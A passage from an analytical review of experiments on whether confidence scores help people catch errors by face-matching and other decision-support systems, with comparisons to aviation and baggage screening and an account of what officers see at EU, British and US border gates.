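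The closest evidence on how a misleading score affects a reviewer comes from untrained people and a different task. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 people compared a robbery suspect's photo with three candidates that face recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated faces with higher scores as more similar to the suspect. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.2 for the face with a score of 98, 3.6 for the one with 90 and 3.2 for the one with 84. None of the candidates was meant to be the suspect, but 74% of participants picked one.

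Trained professionals may respond differently to scores. A peer reviewer of *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* raised this possibility because forensic examiners make more cautious decisions and fewer confident errors than untrained people. But although the professionals in Ng's study were also more cautious about the system than novices, its wrong labels misled them about as often as they misled novices.

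## A score beside the label when the system is wrong

Ng decided which pairs to mislabel, so the scores beside the wrong labels gave little sign of a mistake. Kokje and colleagues instead used real software's mistakes and the scores it gave those pairs. Their third experiment is therefore the most direct test so far of whether a score helps people catch a face-matching system's errors.

Seventy-five people living in Germany judged 160 pairs of male faces in four blocks of 40. In two blocks they saw only the system's label. In the other two they also saw the similarity score as a percentage, with matches above 60%. Each set of 80 pairs contained six wrong labels, three on match pairs and three on mismatch pairs, so the system was right 92.5% of the time, though participants weren't told this. They answered on a six-point scale from "definite mismatch" to "definite match", which recorded both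 their decision and how sure they were.

The same people used both displays, unlike in the experiments by Carragher and Hancock and by Mueller and colleagues. The faces were probably balanced across the displays, although the paper mentions balancing only the order of the displays. If each display had shown its own set of faces, chance differences in difficulty would have made the published uncertainty ranges much wider than they are.

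### Where the gain came from

People were 1.13 percentage points more accurate overall with the score. The gain came entirely from pairs the system had labelled correctly. When the label was wrong, average accuracy was slightly lower with the score.

The published analysis measures these effects in odds, meaning the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of an incorrect one. When the label was right, showing the score multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.36. The analysis then gives a correction of 0.54 for wrong labels, so the score's effect on those pairs was

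1.36 × 0.54 = 0.73

A value below 1 means people did worse with the score. The table converts the odds into percentages for a typical participant judging a typical pair.

| Label | Correct with label only | Correct with label and score | Effect of the score on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 96% | 97% | × 1.36 (p < .001) |
| Wrong | 70% | 63% | × 0.73 (p = .102) |

The seven-point drop in the second row was not statistically significant. The p value implies a plausible range for the odds ratio of about 0.51 to 1.06, corresponding to anything from a loss of 16 points to a gain of about one. The experiment therefore makes a large improvement in catching errors unlikely, at least for these faces, but it doesn't establish that the score made people worse at it.

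The difference between the two rows is better supported (p = .002). The score helped more when the label was right than when it was wrong, which is the opposite of what a score that worked as a warning would do.

Kokje and colleagues suggest that the score may have made people better at telling match pairs from mismatch pairs, because sensitivity (d′) rose on correctly labelled pairs. But, as with Fysh and Bindemann's labels, following correct labels raises d′ even when people see nothing more in the faces. Kokje and colleagues also found that people relied on the system more when they saw scores, so greater reliance is the simpler explanation.

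One result favours the score. With it, 33 of the 75 participants were more accurate than the system alone, compared with 26 who saw only labels. To beat the system, a person must correct more labels than they wrongly overrule. Some of the seven extra people may therefore have beaten it by overruling fewer right labels, without correcting more errors.

A gain that occurs only when the label is correct has limited value for a border agency, because the agency could get the same benefit, and more, by letting the gate decide those cases without an officer. The experiment also provides little evidence about impostors in particular, because each display included only three mismatch pairs labelled "match", and the main analysis combined them with the match pairs labelled "mismatch".

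Mismatches were common in this test, too. Kokje and colleagues made them rare in their second experiment, but showed labels without scores. Each of the two blocks with rare mismatches also had only one mismatch pair labelled "match". How a score affects people's ability to catch a rare impostor whom the system has accepted therefore remains untested.

### More certainty, right or wrong

The researchers measured certainty by whether people called their answer a guess, likely or definite, regardless of which answer they chose. Showing the score multiplied the odds of a more certain answer by 1.17 (p < .001). The effect was almost the same for right and wrong labels, with a correction for wrong labels of only 1.02 (p = .896).

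Without the score, a wrong label made people less certain, multiplying the odds of a more certain answer by 0.42, presumably because the faces didn't seem to fit the label. Adding the score made people somewhat more certain in these cases too, but it didn't make them more accurate.

The measure of certainty ignores whether a person agrees with the label, so someone who answers "definite match" beside the label "mismatch" counts as very certain. The rise in certainty on wrongly labelled pairs could therefore include people who became surer that the system was wrong. The accuracy results give no sign that this happened often, but they can't rule it out.

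People also seemed unaware of the change. After each block, they rated their confidence in their decisions, the difficulty of the task and the usefulness of the system from 1 to 10. None of these ratings showed the same benefit from the score. An agency that tested a display by asking officers how confident it made them could miss an effect on their decisions.

### Scores close to the cut-off

The wrong labels mostly had scores near the 60% cut-off. For instance, two different men might score 63% and appear with the label "match". A score that close to the cut-off was a sign that the label might be wrong, but people didn't overrule more wrong labels when they could see the scores.

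Kokje and colleagues also checked whether people's ratings followed the score. When the label was right, each additional percentage point of similarity multiplied the odds of a rating closer to "definite match" by 1.08, so a ten-point increase more than doubled those odds. When the label was wrong, each point multiplied the odds by about 0.99 (1.08 × 0.92), so ratings hardly changed with the score.

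Ratings could rise with the score when the system was right, and show little trend when it was wrong, even if nobody looked at the score. This pattern therefore doesn't establish that people used the score only when the system was right. High scores come with the label "match" and low scores with "mismatch", so people who follow correct labels will give higher ratings to pairs with higher scores. When the labels are wrong, the scores vary less and the label contradicts how the faces look. Some people follow the label and others go by the faces, so there is little overall trend.

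Kokje and colleagues used only the blocks with scores for this analysis. It therefore lacks the label-only comparison that Mueller and colleagues made, and can't show how much the number itself influenced people.

Participants may have ignored the warning because they didn't know where the cut-off was, since the published procedure doesn't mention telling them. A follow-up study makes it less likely that this was the only reason. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of faces and the same software, but told participants that pairs scoring above 60% were classified as matches. They also offered a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants.

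All 77 participants in this experiment saw a label with every pair. The score appeared beside it automatically in half the blocks, and in the other half people had to press a key to see it. They pressed the key on only 12.6% of pairs, so the second condition was close to showing the label alone. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two conditions, whether the label was right or wrong.

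Even with the cut-off explained, always displaying the score had no clear benefit. The experiment can't show how much the explanation helped, because everyone received it. It also had few wrong labels, as the researchers acknowledge, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

Knowing the cut-off may not be enough, because it doesn't tell people how close a score has to be before they should doubt the label. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten of 80 pairs score within five points of the cut-off, and that five of those ten labels are wrong, compared with only one of the other 70. A reviewer who knew this would rely on her own judgement for the ten close pairs and mostly on the label for the rest. If she knew only that the cut-off was 60%, she would have to guess whether a score of 63% was close enough to doubt the label. Neither experiment gave participants error rates for different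 ranges of scores.

In the follow-up, people asked for a score on 19.9% of pairs with wrong labels and 12.0% of pairs with right ones, which suggests they had some sense of which labels to doubt. But right labels were so much more common that about 88% of the requests were still for correctly labeled pairs.

After people asked for a score, they agreed with the label less often. When the label was right, this made them less accurate than when the score appeared automatically, with the odds of a correct answer multiplied by 0.70 (p = .014). The researchers infer that people asked because they already doubted the label, and that seeing the score didn't reassure them.

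That is plausible, but people chose when to ask, so they may have asked about harder pairs. For wrong labels, for example, average accuracy was highest when people had asked for the score. Yet in the statistical model, which allows for differences between people and pairs, the odds of a correct answer were slightly lower than with the automatic display (0.70 × 1.31 = 0.92). Neither comparison shows a significant advantage. The researchers' conclusion that similarity scores were "actually detrimental" overall is therefore stronger than these comparisons justify.

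### Does a score strengthen belief in the label?

Kokje and colleagues propose that a score beside a label makes people more confident in the label, while a score on its own makes them weigh the evidence for themselves. This would explain why their participants became more certain overall, while people who saw only a score in Mueller and colleagues' experiment adjusted their certainty to its value.

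A label gives the reader an answer before she has to interpret the score. If the screen shows "match" and 63%, she can take the 63% as support for the match without asking where the cut-off is. If the screen shows only the score, she has to compare it with the cut-off to get an answer, and may notice how close the two are.

The software works out the label from the score and the cut-off, so the label adds no evidence for someone who knows both numbers. A person who treats the score and the label as separate reasons to believe the faces match counts the same evidence twice. This could happen even if the score were perfectly accurate.

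*Factors influencing AI-supported decision-making in one-to-one face matching*, a conference summary of the experiments by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, called the displays with scores "explainable AI predictions". The later paper is more careful and notes that the score didn't really explain the label. An officer can't tell from a score of 63% whether the software relied on the eyes, the jaw or the lighting. The researchers suggest that merely showing extra information may have increased trust in the system, as misleading explanations have done in other tasks.

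The evidence for this account is indirect. The researchers compared their results with those of Mueller and colleagues, but the two experiments differed in much more than whether a label accompanied the score. The London participants also knew the threshold, rated each pair before seeing the system's output, and worked with a system that made no errors. Any of these differences could have changed how people used the score.

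A direct test would randomly assign people to see a label, a score, or both, with the same faces and the same explanation of the cut-off. It would also vary the score shown with each wrong decision. For example, some people could see two different men with a score of 62%, and others could see the same two men with 90%. If scores strengthen belief in labels, people who see "match" and 62% should accept the match more often, and with more certainty, than people who see 62% alone. If people use a score near the cut-off as a warning, they should catch more errors at 62% than at 90%.

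To test whether knowing the cut-off matters, the researchers could explain it to only half of the people who see both the score and the label. They would also need to record whether each person answered "match" or "no match", along with how certain they were, to distinguish growing trust in the label from growing confidence in overruling it.

Such a test would have to be larger than the existing ones. Judging by the uncertainty in the third experiment, it would need more than 300 people, each using both displays with six wrong labels per display, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs. More wrong labels would mean fewer people were needed, but would make the system less like one an airport would use.

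### One accuracy figure for every pair

An agency could instead tell officers how accurate the system is overall. Kokje and colleagues tested this in their first experiment, using the stated accuracies of 95% and 70% described earlier. Each of the 94 students also judged one block in which the system's accuracy was "unknown" and one with no help. The same software supplied all the labels, and the researchers rotated the blocks of faces so that each appeared in all four conditions.

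Compared with no help, labels multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.34 when the stated accuracy was 95%, 1.19 when it was 70%, and 1.36 when it was unknown. The difference between 1.36 and 1.34 is negligible (p = .838), although the paper's abstract says people improved most when they had no accuracy figure. The gain at 70% was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .056).

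The score's effect is clearer when we look at right and wrong labels separately. These percentages, calculated from the published odds ratios, are again for a typical person and a typical pair of faces.

| Stated accuracy | Correct when the label was right | Correct when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

When people read that the system was 95% accurate, their answers depended more on whether the label was right. The gap between right and wrong labels was significantly wider than with a stated accuracy of 70% (p = .019) or an unknown accuracy (p = .045). However, no two figures within either column differed significantly, and only 14 of the 192 pairs had wrong labels. The follow-up paper's statement that participants adjusted their reliance to the stated accuracy is stronger than these results justify.

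Carragher and Hancock had found little effect of giving people a true accuracy figure. The two studies give little reason to expect that stating a system's accuracy will improve decisions. But they don't show that agencies should withhold it, because the 70% figure was false and the 95% figure was slightly too high.

The low accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs may not be entirely due to the labels. Of the 14 pairs that the software got wrong, 11 came from a collection of Arab faces and three from a collection of White faces. 88% of the students were White, and people tend to be worse at matching faces of other ethnic groups, so these students may have found many of the pairs hard even without labels. The researchers compared accuracy on these pairs with unaided accuracy in general, which doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the difficulty of the pairs. The comparisons between stated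 accuracy figures are more reliable because the same pairs appeared with each figure.

The students also needed less help than officers probably would. The two photos in each pair were taken minutes apart, and 30 of the 94 students, without seeing any labels, were more accurate than the software. At an airport, the passport photo may be years old and the software is usually much better than the officer, so relying less on the system would do more harm.

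A single accuracy figure involves a trade-off because it applies to every pair. In the table, stating 70% instead of 95% raised people's accuracy by about seven points when the label was wrong and lowered it by about one point when the label was right. But there were nearly 13 right labels for every wrong one, so the total number of correct answers fell.

A score for each pair could avoid the trade-off if people relied on the label less when the score was near the cut-off and more elsewhere. In the third experiment, showing scores had an effect closer to that of stating a high accuracy. People accepted more correct labels and, if anything, more incorrect ones.

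## Confidence displays in cockpits, baggage screening and other tasks

The idea that people can learn when to trust a machine from a changing confidence score comes largely from aviation. Ice can build up on an aircraft during an approach, and the wrong response can cause a stall. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a decision aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw continual updates of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

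The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

The pilots could tell from the aircraft's behaviour whether they had done the right thing, while they still had time to change it. A pilot who saw low confidence could watch for signs of trouble and try something else, but an officer who lets an impostor through gets no such sign. The experiment can't show how much the confidence display would have helped pilots who had to decide once and never learned the outcome.

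Du, Huang and Yang (2019) note in *Not all information is equal* that later studies had mixed results. People telling friendly soldiers from hostile ones relied on an identification aid more appropriately when they knew how often its warnings were right. But in a sonar task, rings showing the likelihood that a target was present did not help people tell targets from noise.

### Better-placed trust, the same accuracy

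Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested a confidence score under unusually good conditions. They asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and years of education. A model made the same prediction, and its confidence scores were calibrated. Participants saw each score as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people.

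Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. For each of these 40, they made their own prediction, saw the model's output, and chose which answer to use. After every case they learned whether their prediction and the model's were correct, and they earned five cents for a correct final answer and lost two for a wrong one. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence score. The researchers drew the same number of cases from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so that participants would see many cases in which the model's confidence was low.

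People who saw the model's confidence score adopted its answer more often when the score was above 80%, and if anything less often when the score was below 60%. Those who didn't see the score adopted the model's answer about equally often at every level. The score had the same effect on people who had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its prediction.

Yet the score didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers. On their own, people were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. When the model's confidence was low, people were even less accurate than it was, so relying on their own judgement didn't help.

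We can make this explanation more exact. When a person and a system disagree on a two-way question, one of them must be right. Take all the cases in one confidence band, and let h be the person's accuracy alone, a the system's accuracy, and s the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. If the person can't tell which disagreements to concede, then

final accuracy = h + s × (a − h)

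A score changes s, so it raises accuracy only in bands where a and h differ, and in proportion to that difference. The table applies this to the income task. The model's accuracy in each band follows from its calibration, but the other figures are invented to fit the published averages and the general pattern of switching.

| Model's confidence | Model right | Person right alone | Change in switching due to the score | Change in final accuracy |
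|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 52% | −10 points | −0.3 points |
| 60–70% | 65% | 57% | 0 | 0 |
| 70–80% | 75% | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| 80–90% | 85% | 72% | +20 points | +2.6 points |
| 90–100% | 95% | 80% | +25 points | +3.8 points |

Averaged over the five bands, the gain is about 1.2 points, or one more correct answer in about 80. With 36 people in each group giving 40 answers each, chance would often produce a difference of that size. The score may have helped slightly without the experiment detecting it, since a large change in trust can produce only a small change in accuracy.

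The formula also shows that a person and a system can do better together than the system alone only if the person is more accurate than the system on some group of cases and knows which cases those are. In the income task, people were not more accurate than the system on any group of cases.

Zhang and colleagues hid a person's marital status from the model and told half the participants that they had this extra fact. This made no significant difference to how much people trusted the model, probably because marital status added too little to the other seven facts. On ordinary cases, a model trained without it was right 83% of the time, compared with 84% for the full model.

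### Three ways to describe the same detector

An agency can also tell its staff how reliable a system is without giving a score for each case, and some ways are much more useful than others. Du and colleagues asked 60 students to keep a drifting circle centred on a screen while searching for people in photographs from simulated drones. A detector played a spoken "Danger" alert when it found someone. Students could see only one task at a time, so they lost points on the circle task whenever they looked at the photographs.

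Each student saw one kind of reliability figure throughout. For the less reliable of two detectors, the figures were:

- Overall success rate: the detector was right 74% of the time.
- Predictive values: 54% of its alarms were true, and 92% of its silences were right.
- Detection rates: it raised an alarm for 87% of threats and stayed silent for 69% of safe scenes.

All three descriptions come from the same 50 trials. The researchers made sure every student could calculate the relevant figures from an example before starting. The table shows how often students trusted the detector when it was silent, without checking the photographs, and how well they did.

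| Figures on the screen | Trusted silence (less / more reliable detector) | Threat detection accuracy | Total score on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 47% / 80% | 84% / 90% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84% / 91% | 86% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| Detection rates | 38% / 60% | 85% / 90% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

Students who saw the detection rates checked the photographs far more than they needed to and scored worse on the other task. Detection rates are hard to act on because they describe how often the detector responds when a threat is present, but the user needs to know how likely a threat is when the detector is silent. The students would have had to work that out with Bayes' rule, using a base rate they had not been given.

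Border agencies face a similar problem. False match and false non-match rates are also detection rates, so an officer can't act on them without knowing the base rate.

As in the income task, accuracy on the aided task didn't differ significantly between the groups, but students saved time for their other work. A confidence display might let an officer who watches several gates spend less time on easy cases, even if she catches no more impostors. Experiments that measure only accuracy wouldn't measure this benefit.

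Students' trust ratings didn't differ between the groups either, although their behaviour did. The experiment had no group without reliability figures, so it can't show whether any of the three was better than giving no figures.

### Red frames on suitcases

Baggage screening resembles a passport gate more closely, because professionals make quick decisions about images, real threats are rare, and software offers advice. In a common design, the software draws a red frame around anything in the X-ray image that might be an explosive. The frame is a label without a score, because it looks the same whether the software's confidence is high or low. In some countries, the screener then decides whether to clear the bag or send it for a second search, but most countries send every bag with an alarm straight to that search.

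Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners with simulated explosives detection software. *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, the Swiss research centre behind the study, describes the results. One version detected 86% of explosives and raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags, which was typical of equipment then in use. Three in ten of its alarms were true. Another detected 60% of explosives and raised false alarms on 5% of harmless bags, so half of its alarms were true. A third, which imitated an airport that switches the software on for only a quarter of bags, detected 21% of explosives, and three in ten of its alarms were true.

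Screeners acted on 48% of alarms when half were true, and on 28% and 32% when three in ten were true, so on average their trust was almost perfectly calibrated. But with the version that raised the most false alarms, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which, without wires and detonators, look like harmless organic material. Screeners using the software caught fewer of these explosives than the software had flagged by itself.

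Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to alarms after many false ones. The screeners acted on true alarms more often than on false ones, and they cleared most of the harmless bags. But when the target was hard to see, they couldn't tell true alarms from false ones well enough. Trusting alarms the right amount on average doesn't help much if screeners can't judge whether to trust the alarm for a particular bag.

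The problem is probably worse at real airports. CASRA estimates that 1–2% of the images a screener sees contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated for training and testing. At that rate, about 4–8% of alarms from the 86% system would be correct. If one traveller in a thousand is an impostor, a face gate's refusals are even less likely to be correct. An officer who clears almost everyone the gate refuses will nearly always be right, and will have little reason to check the next refusal carefully.

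For systems whose alarms are mostly false, CASRA recommends that screeners send every flagged bag for a second search. Searching the bag or testing it for traces of explosives provides new evidence, unlike looking at the same X-ray image again. Comparing the same two faces again doesn't provide new evidence either.

Expertise also affects who benefits. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*) found that an aid that was right 75% of the time helped students find guns and knives but gave certified screeners no measurable benefit. The screeners followed its advice more often than the students did, though both groups rated their trust in it similarly. The researchers suggest that the screeners used the aid mainly to confirm what they had already seen. Each group had only 15 people, so the experiment could have missed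 a small benefit.

Alarms can also make people worse at tasks the alarms aren't meant to help with. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 99 screeners who were looking for bombs, guns and knives with help from an explosives detector. When the detector sometimes framed a harmless object in a bag that contained a gun or knife elsewhere, the screeners' miss rate for knives was roughly eight percentage points higher. Their trust ratings didn't change.

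### Adding levels to the alarm

An alarm with several levels gives some of the information that a plain frame leaves out. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared two-way alarms, "Danger" and "Safe", with four-way alarms that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Eighteen graduate students each searched 100 bags with each kind of alarm, and 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item. The system was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Six students worked at each accuracy rate, and they knew what it was.

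Four-level alarms gave no overall advantage. Performance with the two kinds of alarm didn't differ significantly at 70% and 80% reliability, and at 90% the students did clearly worse with four levels. Their sensitivity (d′) in that condition was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the system alone.

This is surprising, because the extra levels contained the right information. The design called for these results in every 100 bags at 90% reliability:

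| Message | Item present | Item absent | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 3 of 27 |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 4 of 7 |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 2 of 9 |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 1 of 57 |

Six of the system's ten errors fell among the 16 uncertain bags. A student who accepted "Danger" and "Safe" and searched the rest carefully would have had a good chance of beating the system. But the messages did not include error rates, and "Warning" sounds like a reason to stop the bag even though most bags with that message were harmless. The uncertain bags, for which students had to rely on their own judgment, were also harder to search.

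Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable systems and two-way alarms suit reliable ones. The study had only six students in each group, so this conclusion needs more testing before it is adopted as a rule. As in the face-matching experiments, identifying the doubtful cases wasn't enough to make people handle them well. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* likewise found that people working with an aid performed worse than they would have if they had ideally combined its evidence with their own.

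### Would people notice a wrong number?

People gained little from the income model's confidence scores, even though the scores were accurate. At a checkpoint, the scores might also be too high, and staff could discover this only by comparing many scores with their outcomes.

Suppose a display shows 90% for decisions that are right 75% of the time. In ten such decisions, a user expects one error and will see two or three on average. But about a quarter of users will see one error or none, so the display will look accurate or even cautious to them. After 40 decisions, only about 2% of users will have seen four or fewer errors, four being the average if the 90% were accurate. People in the income task saw just eight cases in each confidence band after practice, with feedback on every one, whereas an officer seldom learns the outcome.

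Without feedback, users have to judge a system by whether its answers look right to them. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this with worthless advice. Its 295 participants were shown 80 faces, half of them real photographs and half generated by AI. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI or from other people, that was right exactly half the time, and no confidence score was shown.

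The advice seems to have pulled participants towards wrong answers more than towards right ones, although this conclusion relies on a comparison with a different group of people. From the published averages, participants agreed with about 76% of the correct predictions and 43% of the wrong ones. In an earlier study, people judging these faces without advice were right about 72% of the time. Someone equally accurate who ignored the predictions would have agreed with 72% of the correct ones and 28% of the wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues infer that participants used the advice strategically because they agreed with correct predictions more often than with wrong ones, but someone who ignored the advice would have done so too.

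Among people who believed the advice came from an AI, those with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Among people who believed the advice came from humans, attitudes to other people had no such effect.

Misleading scores also swayed people in the simulated police searches described earlier, where they had no way to find out that the scores were random. An agency therefore can't count on its officers to notice an overconfident display, and has to check the scores itself against pairs with known answers.

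### What would have to be true at a border

Showing confidence scores didn't improve decisions in the income task or in the third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, but for different reasons. In the income task, people used the score sensibly but had no knowledge to add to the model's prediction. In the face experiment, people could add something, because a typical participant who saw only labels overruled 70% of the wrong ones. But seeing the score didn't lead people to rely more on their own judgment when the label was wrong.

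One likely reason is the form of the number. People can use "correct 9 times out of 10" to decide how far to trust an answer, and they can check that figure against feedback on 60 cases. They can't use "63% similar" this way without error rates, which Kokje and colleagues didn't provide. Their results therefore don't rule out that a calibrated score with feedback would make trust in a face-matching system follow its accuracy, as it did in the income task.

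Better decisions would still depend on how well reviewers do on the pairs that trouble the system. Return to the invented example in which ten of 80 pairs score close to the cut-off, with five wrong labels among them, and the other 70 pairs have one wrong label. The system alone gets 74 pairs right. A reviewer who accepts the label on the 70 clear pairs and judges the ten close ones herself will get

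69 + 10 × (her accuracy on the close pairs)

If she is right on 70% of the close pairs, the total rises to 76. If she is right on half, it stays at 74, however well the display has calibrated her trust. If the close pairs are deceptive enough that she is right on only 40%, it falls to 73.

The evidence on which of these is most realistic is incomplete. In Carragher and Hancock's data, people and the algorithm tended to find the same match pairs difficult, but there was much less overlap in the mismatch pairs they found difficult. A score might therefore help officers more with impostors than with genuine travellers, if the impostors score near the threshold.

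An officer at a desk also has evidence that the software lacks. She can ask a traveller to turn his head or take off his glasses, look for a scar, and ask where he was born. In the experiments that showed people similarity scores, participants had only the same two photographs as the algorithm. Those experiments therefore do not show whether a score would help an officer more in deciding when to gather new evidence than in deciding when to look at the same faces again.

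## What officers see at checkpoints and what the rules require

In most of the face-matching experiments, one person looked at one pair of faces with one piece of advice. An officer who supervises automated gates watches several travellers at once, on a screen that varies with the agency and its supplier. Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015) describe what that screen should contain:

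- It must show at least the overall result of the face check.
- It should also show the photo from the passport chip and the live image used in the comparison.
- Further details of the check should be available when the operator asks for them.

These guidelines aren't law, and they don't list the "further details", so a supplier could include the similarity score or leave it out. A gate that only meets the guidelines therefore shows the officer a label and usually two faces, and shows a score only on request, if at all. In the follow-up experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people seldom asked for the score when it was available only on request, and an officer with a queue to clear may well ask even less often.

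If officers did see a score, it might be the best of several attempts. The gate keeps taking new pictures until one matches or the time runs out, and Frontex recommends logging at least the best score. Repeated attempts give an impostor more chances of a high score, so a best score of 0.65 is usually weaker evidence of a match than 0.65 from a single picture. A calibration based on single pairs of images would overstate the strength of that evidence.

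The guidelines also recommend comparing the photo in the chip with the one printed in the passport, to detect forged pages. The security features printed over the photo can make this check fail for about 10% of genuine passports. Officers who see that alarm could easily learn to dismiss it, as baggage screeners did with theirs.

When a face check fails, the operator decides what to do. According to Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), some systems let the operator accept the traveller from the monitoring station. Otherwise, the operator may send the traveller to an officer for a manual identity check, and to a more thorough "second-line" check if necessary.

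### The Entry/Exit System, Britain and the United States

The EU's Entry/Exit System, which started in October 2025, records short-stay visitors' border crossings along with their facial images and fingerprints. The Schengen Borders Code (consolidated text on EUR-Lex) requires a border guard to receive the results of checks made at self-service machines. The guard then authorises the crossing or refers the traveller to a colleague. The guard must refer the traveller if the results call the traveller's identity into question or leave any doubt.

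The public documents don't show whether guards see a score. The Code's articles on automated checks don't specify whether "results" means a label, a score or the images. A recital reproduced by EU Monitor gives only the purpose, which is to let guards take appropriate decisions. The European Commission has written a practical handbook for authorities using the system, but the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights notes that it isn't public.

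Guards using this system can have better evidence than a second look at the face, such as a fingerprint match. A shift leader at Rome's Fiumicino airport told the agency's researchers that a fingerprint match would be enough if a veil prevented a face check.

Fysh and Bindemann give a second-hand account of British e-gates. They describe an operator's screen that indicates how well the traveller matches the passport photo and gives an alert when there may be a mismatch. That sounds like a score with a label, but the screen could also show the extent of the match as a bar or a colour. Their example comes from the supplier Secunet, not the British government, so it doesn't establish what British officers see today.

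ID Tech Wire's *Privacy Impact Assessment Details Phase II of DHS's Biometric Border Screening Program* (2018) describes a US Customs and Border Protection service that compares departing travellers' faces with those of the people expected on the flight. The system searches a small group, whereas a passport gate performs face verification. After a match, the traveller's information appears on a security officer's tablet.

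*Traveler Verification Service*, a privacy assessment by the Department of Homeland Security, describes what officers did under an earlier version of the programme when the system failed to find a match. An officer either took a foreign traveller's fingerprints with a handheld device and checked them against a database, or carried out an inspection. This procedure depended on whether the system found a match, so it doesn't show whether officers also saw a score.

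| System | What the officer sees | After a failed face match |
|---|---|---|
| EU automated gates, under the Frontex guidelines | Label; both images recommended; details on request | Operator decides, and may send the traveller to a manual check |
| EU Entry/Exit System | "Results", in a form the Code's articles on automated checks don't specify | Referral to a border guard |
| British e-gates, according to Fysh and Bindemann | Extent of the match and a mismatch alert | Operator resolves the case |
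| US departure checks | Traveller's information after a match; whether a score appears is unclear | Fingerprints or an inspection, under the earlier system |

### Half an hour at the monitoring station

Frontex expects the operator to respond to alerts, handle exceptions and watch the queue for suspicious behaviour, as well as compare faces. When travellers arrive continuously, she should spend no more than 30 minutes at a time on this work.

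In field tests, one officer could typically supervise three to ten gates. The operational guidelines advise no more than seven for arrivals and ten for departures. In 2015 the average was about five. France and the Netherlands had three gates per operator, the United Kingdom five and Portugal seven.

The guidelines suggest that an officer could supervise more gates if the screen showed less, with minor details moved to pop-up windows, but that simplifying the screen must not remove information needed for border control. An agency that wants to show a score therefore has to decide whether officers need it. The experiments with scores don't help much with that decision because none of them had participants supervise several gates.

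A gate's most serious error, accepting an impostor, would rarely come up. Suppose an operator supervises five gates, each admitting or refusing one traveller every 20 seconds, so that she sees 450 travellers in half an hour. At Frontex's limits for errors, the gates would refuse about 22 genuine travellers in that time. If one traveller in a thousand is an impostor and the gates accept one impostor in a thousand, they would let through one impostor per million travellers. The operator would work about 2,200 half-hour sessions for each impostor accepted, and the gates would refuse about 50,000 genuine travellers over those sessions.

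These figures are only an illustration, and lookalikes would get through more often. But they show why an officer can't learn from experience which accepted travellers to doubt, even if someone told her about every impostor she missed.

The experiments reproduced some of these conditions much better than others:

| Condition at a checkpoint | Closest laboratory version |
|---|---|
| A few seconds for each face | Hua and colleagues showed pairs for two, five or ten seconds |
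| Very rare impostors | Kokje and colleagues used 5% mismatches in one block, still 50 times the rate in the example above |
| No feedback on missed impostors | Most face-matching experiments gave no feedback on answers |
| Several tasks at once | Du and colleagues combined two tasks, but neither involved matching faces |
| A live traveller | White and colleagues used real people at passport desks, but no algorithm |
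| Serious consequences | Kokje and colleagues offered a bonus for accuracy in their follow-up |

In their experiments, Fysh and Bindemann coloured the labels green, red and yellow to resemble the border operator's screen, and used "unresolved" to represent travellers whom the gate passes to an officer. No experiment with scores combined rare impostors, short viewing times and several gates, so how these pressures interact is unknown. A score that takes time to interpret could become less useful when the officer is rushed.

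Training and staffing impose further limits. In 2024, the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights studied nine border crossing points and surveyed 177 guards. Few guards had received in-person training on the Entry/Exit System, and most had taken online courses. Land and sea crossings often had little capacity for second-line checks, so they could struggle to handle the extra referrals if a display made officers more cautious.

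The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights advises border guards to take particular care with children, people with darker skin and people with facial injuries, because their biometric data may be less reliable. This general advice is sensible, but a guard can't use it to work out how much to discount a particular result.

### What an agency can learn from its own gates

An agency can estimate its gates' false match rate without catching a single impostor. Frontex recommends a procedure that runs alongside the normal checks:

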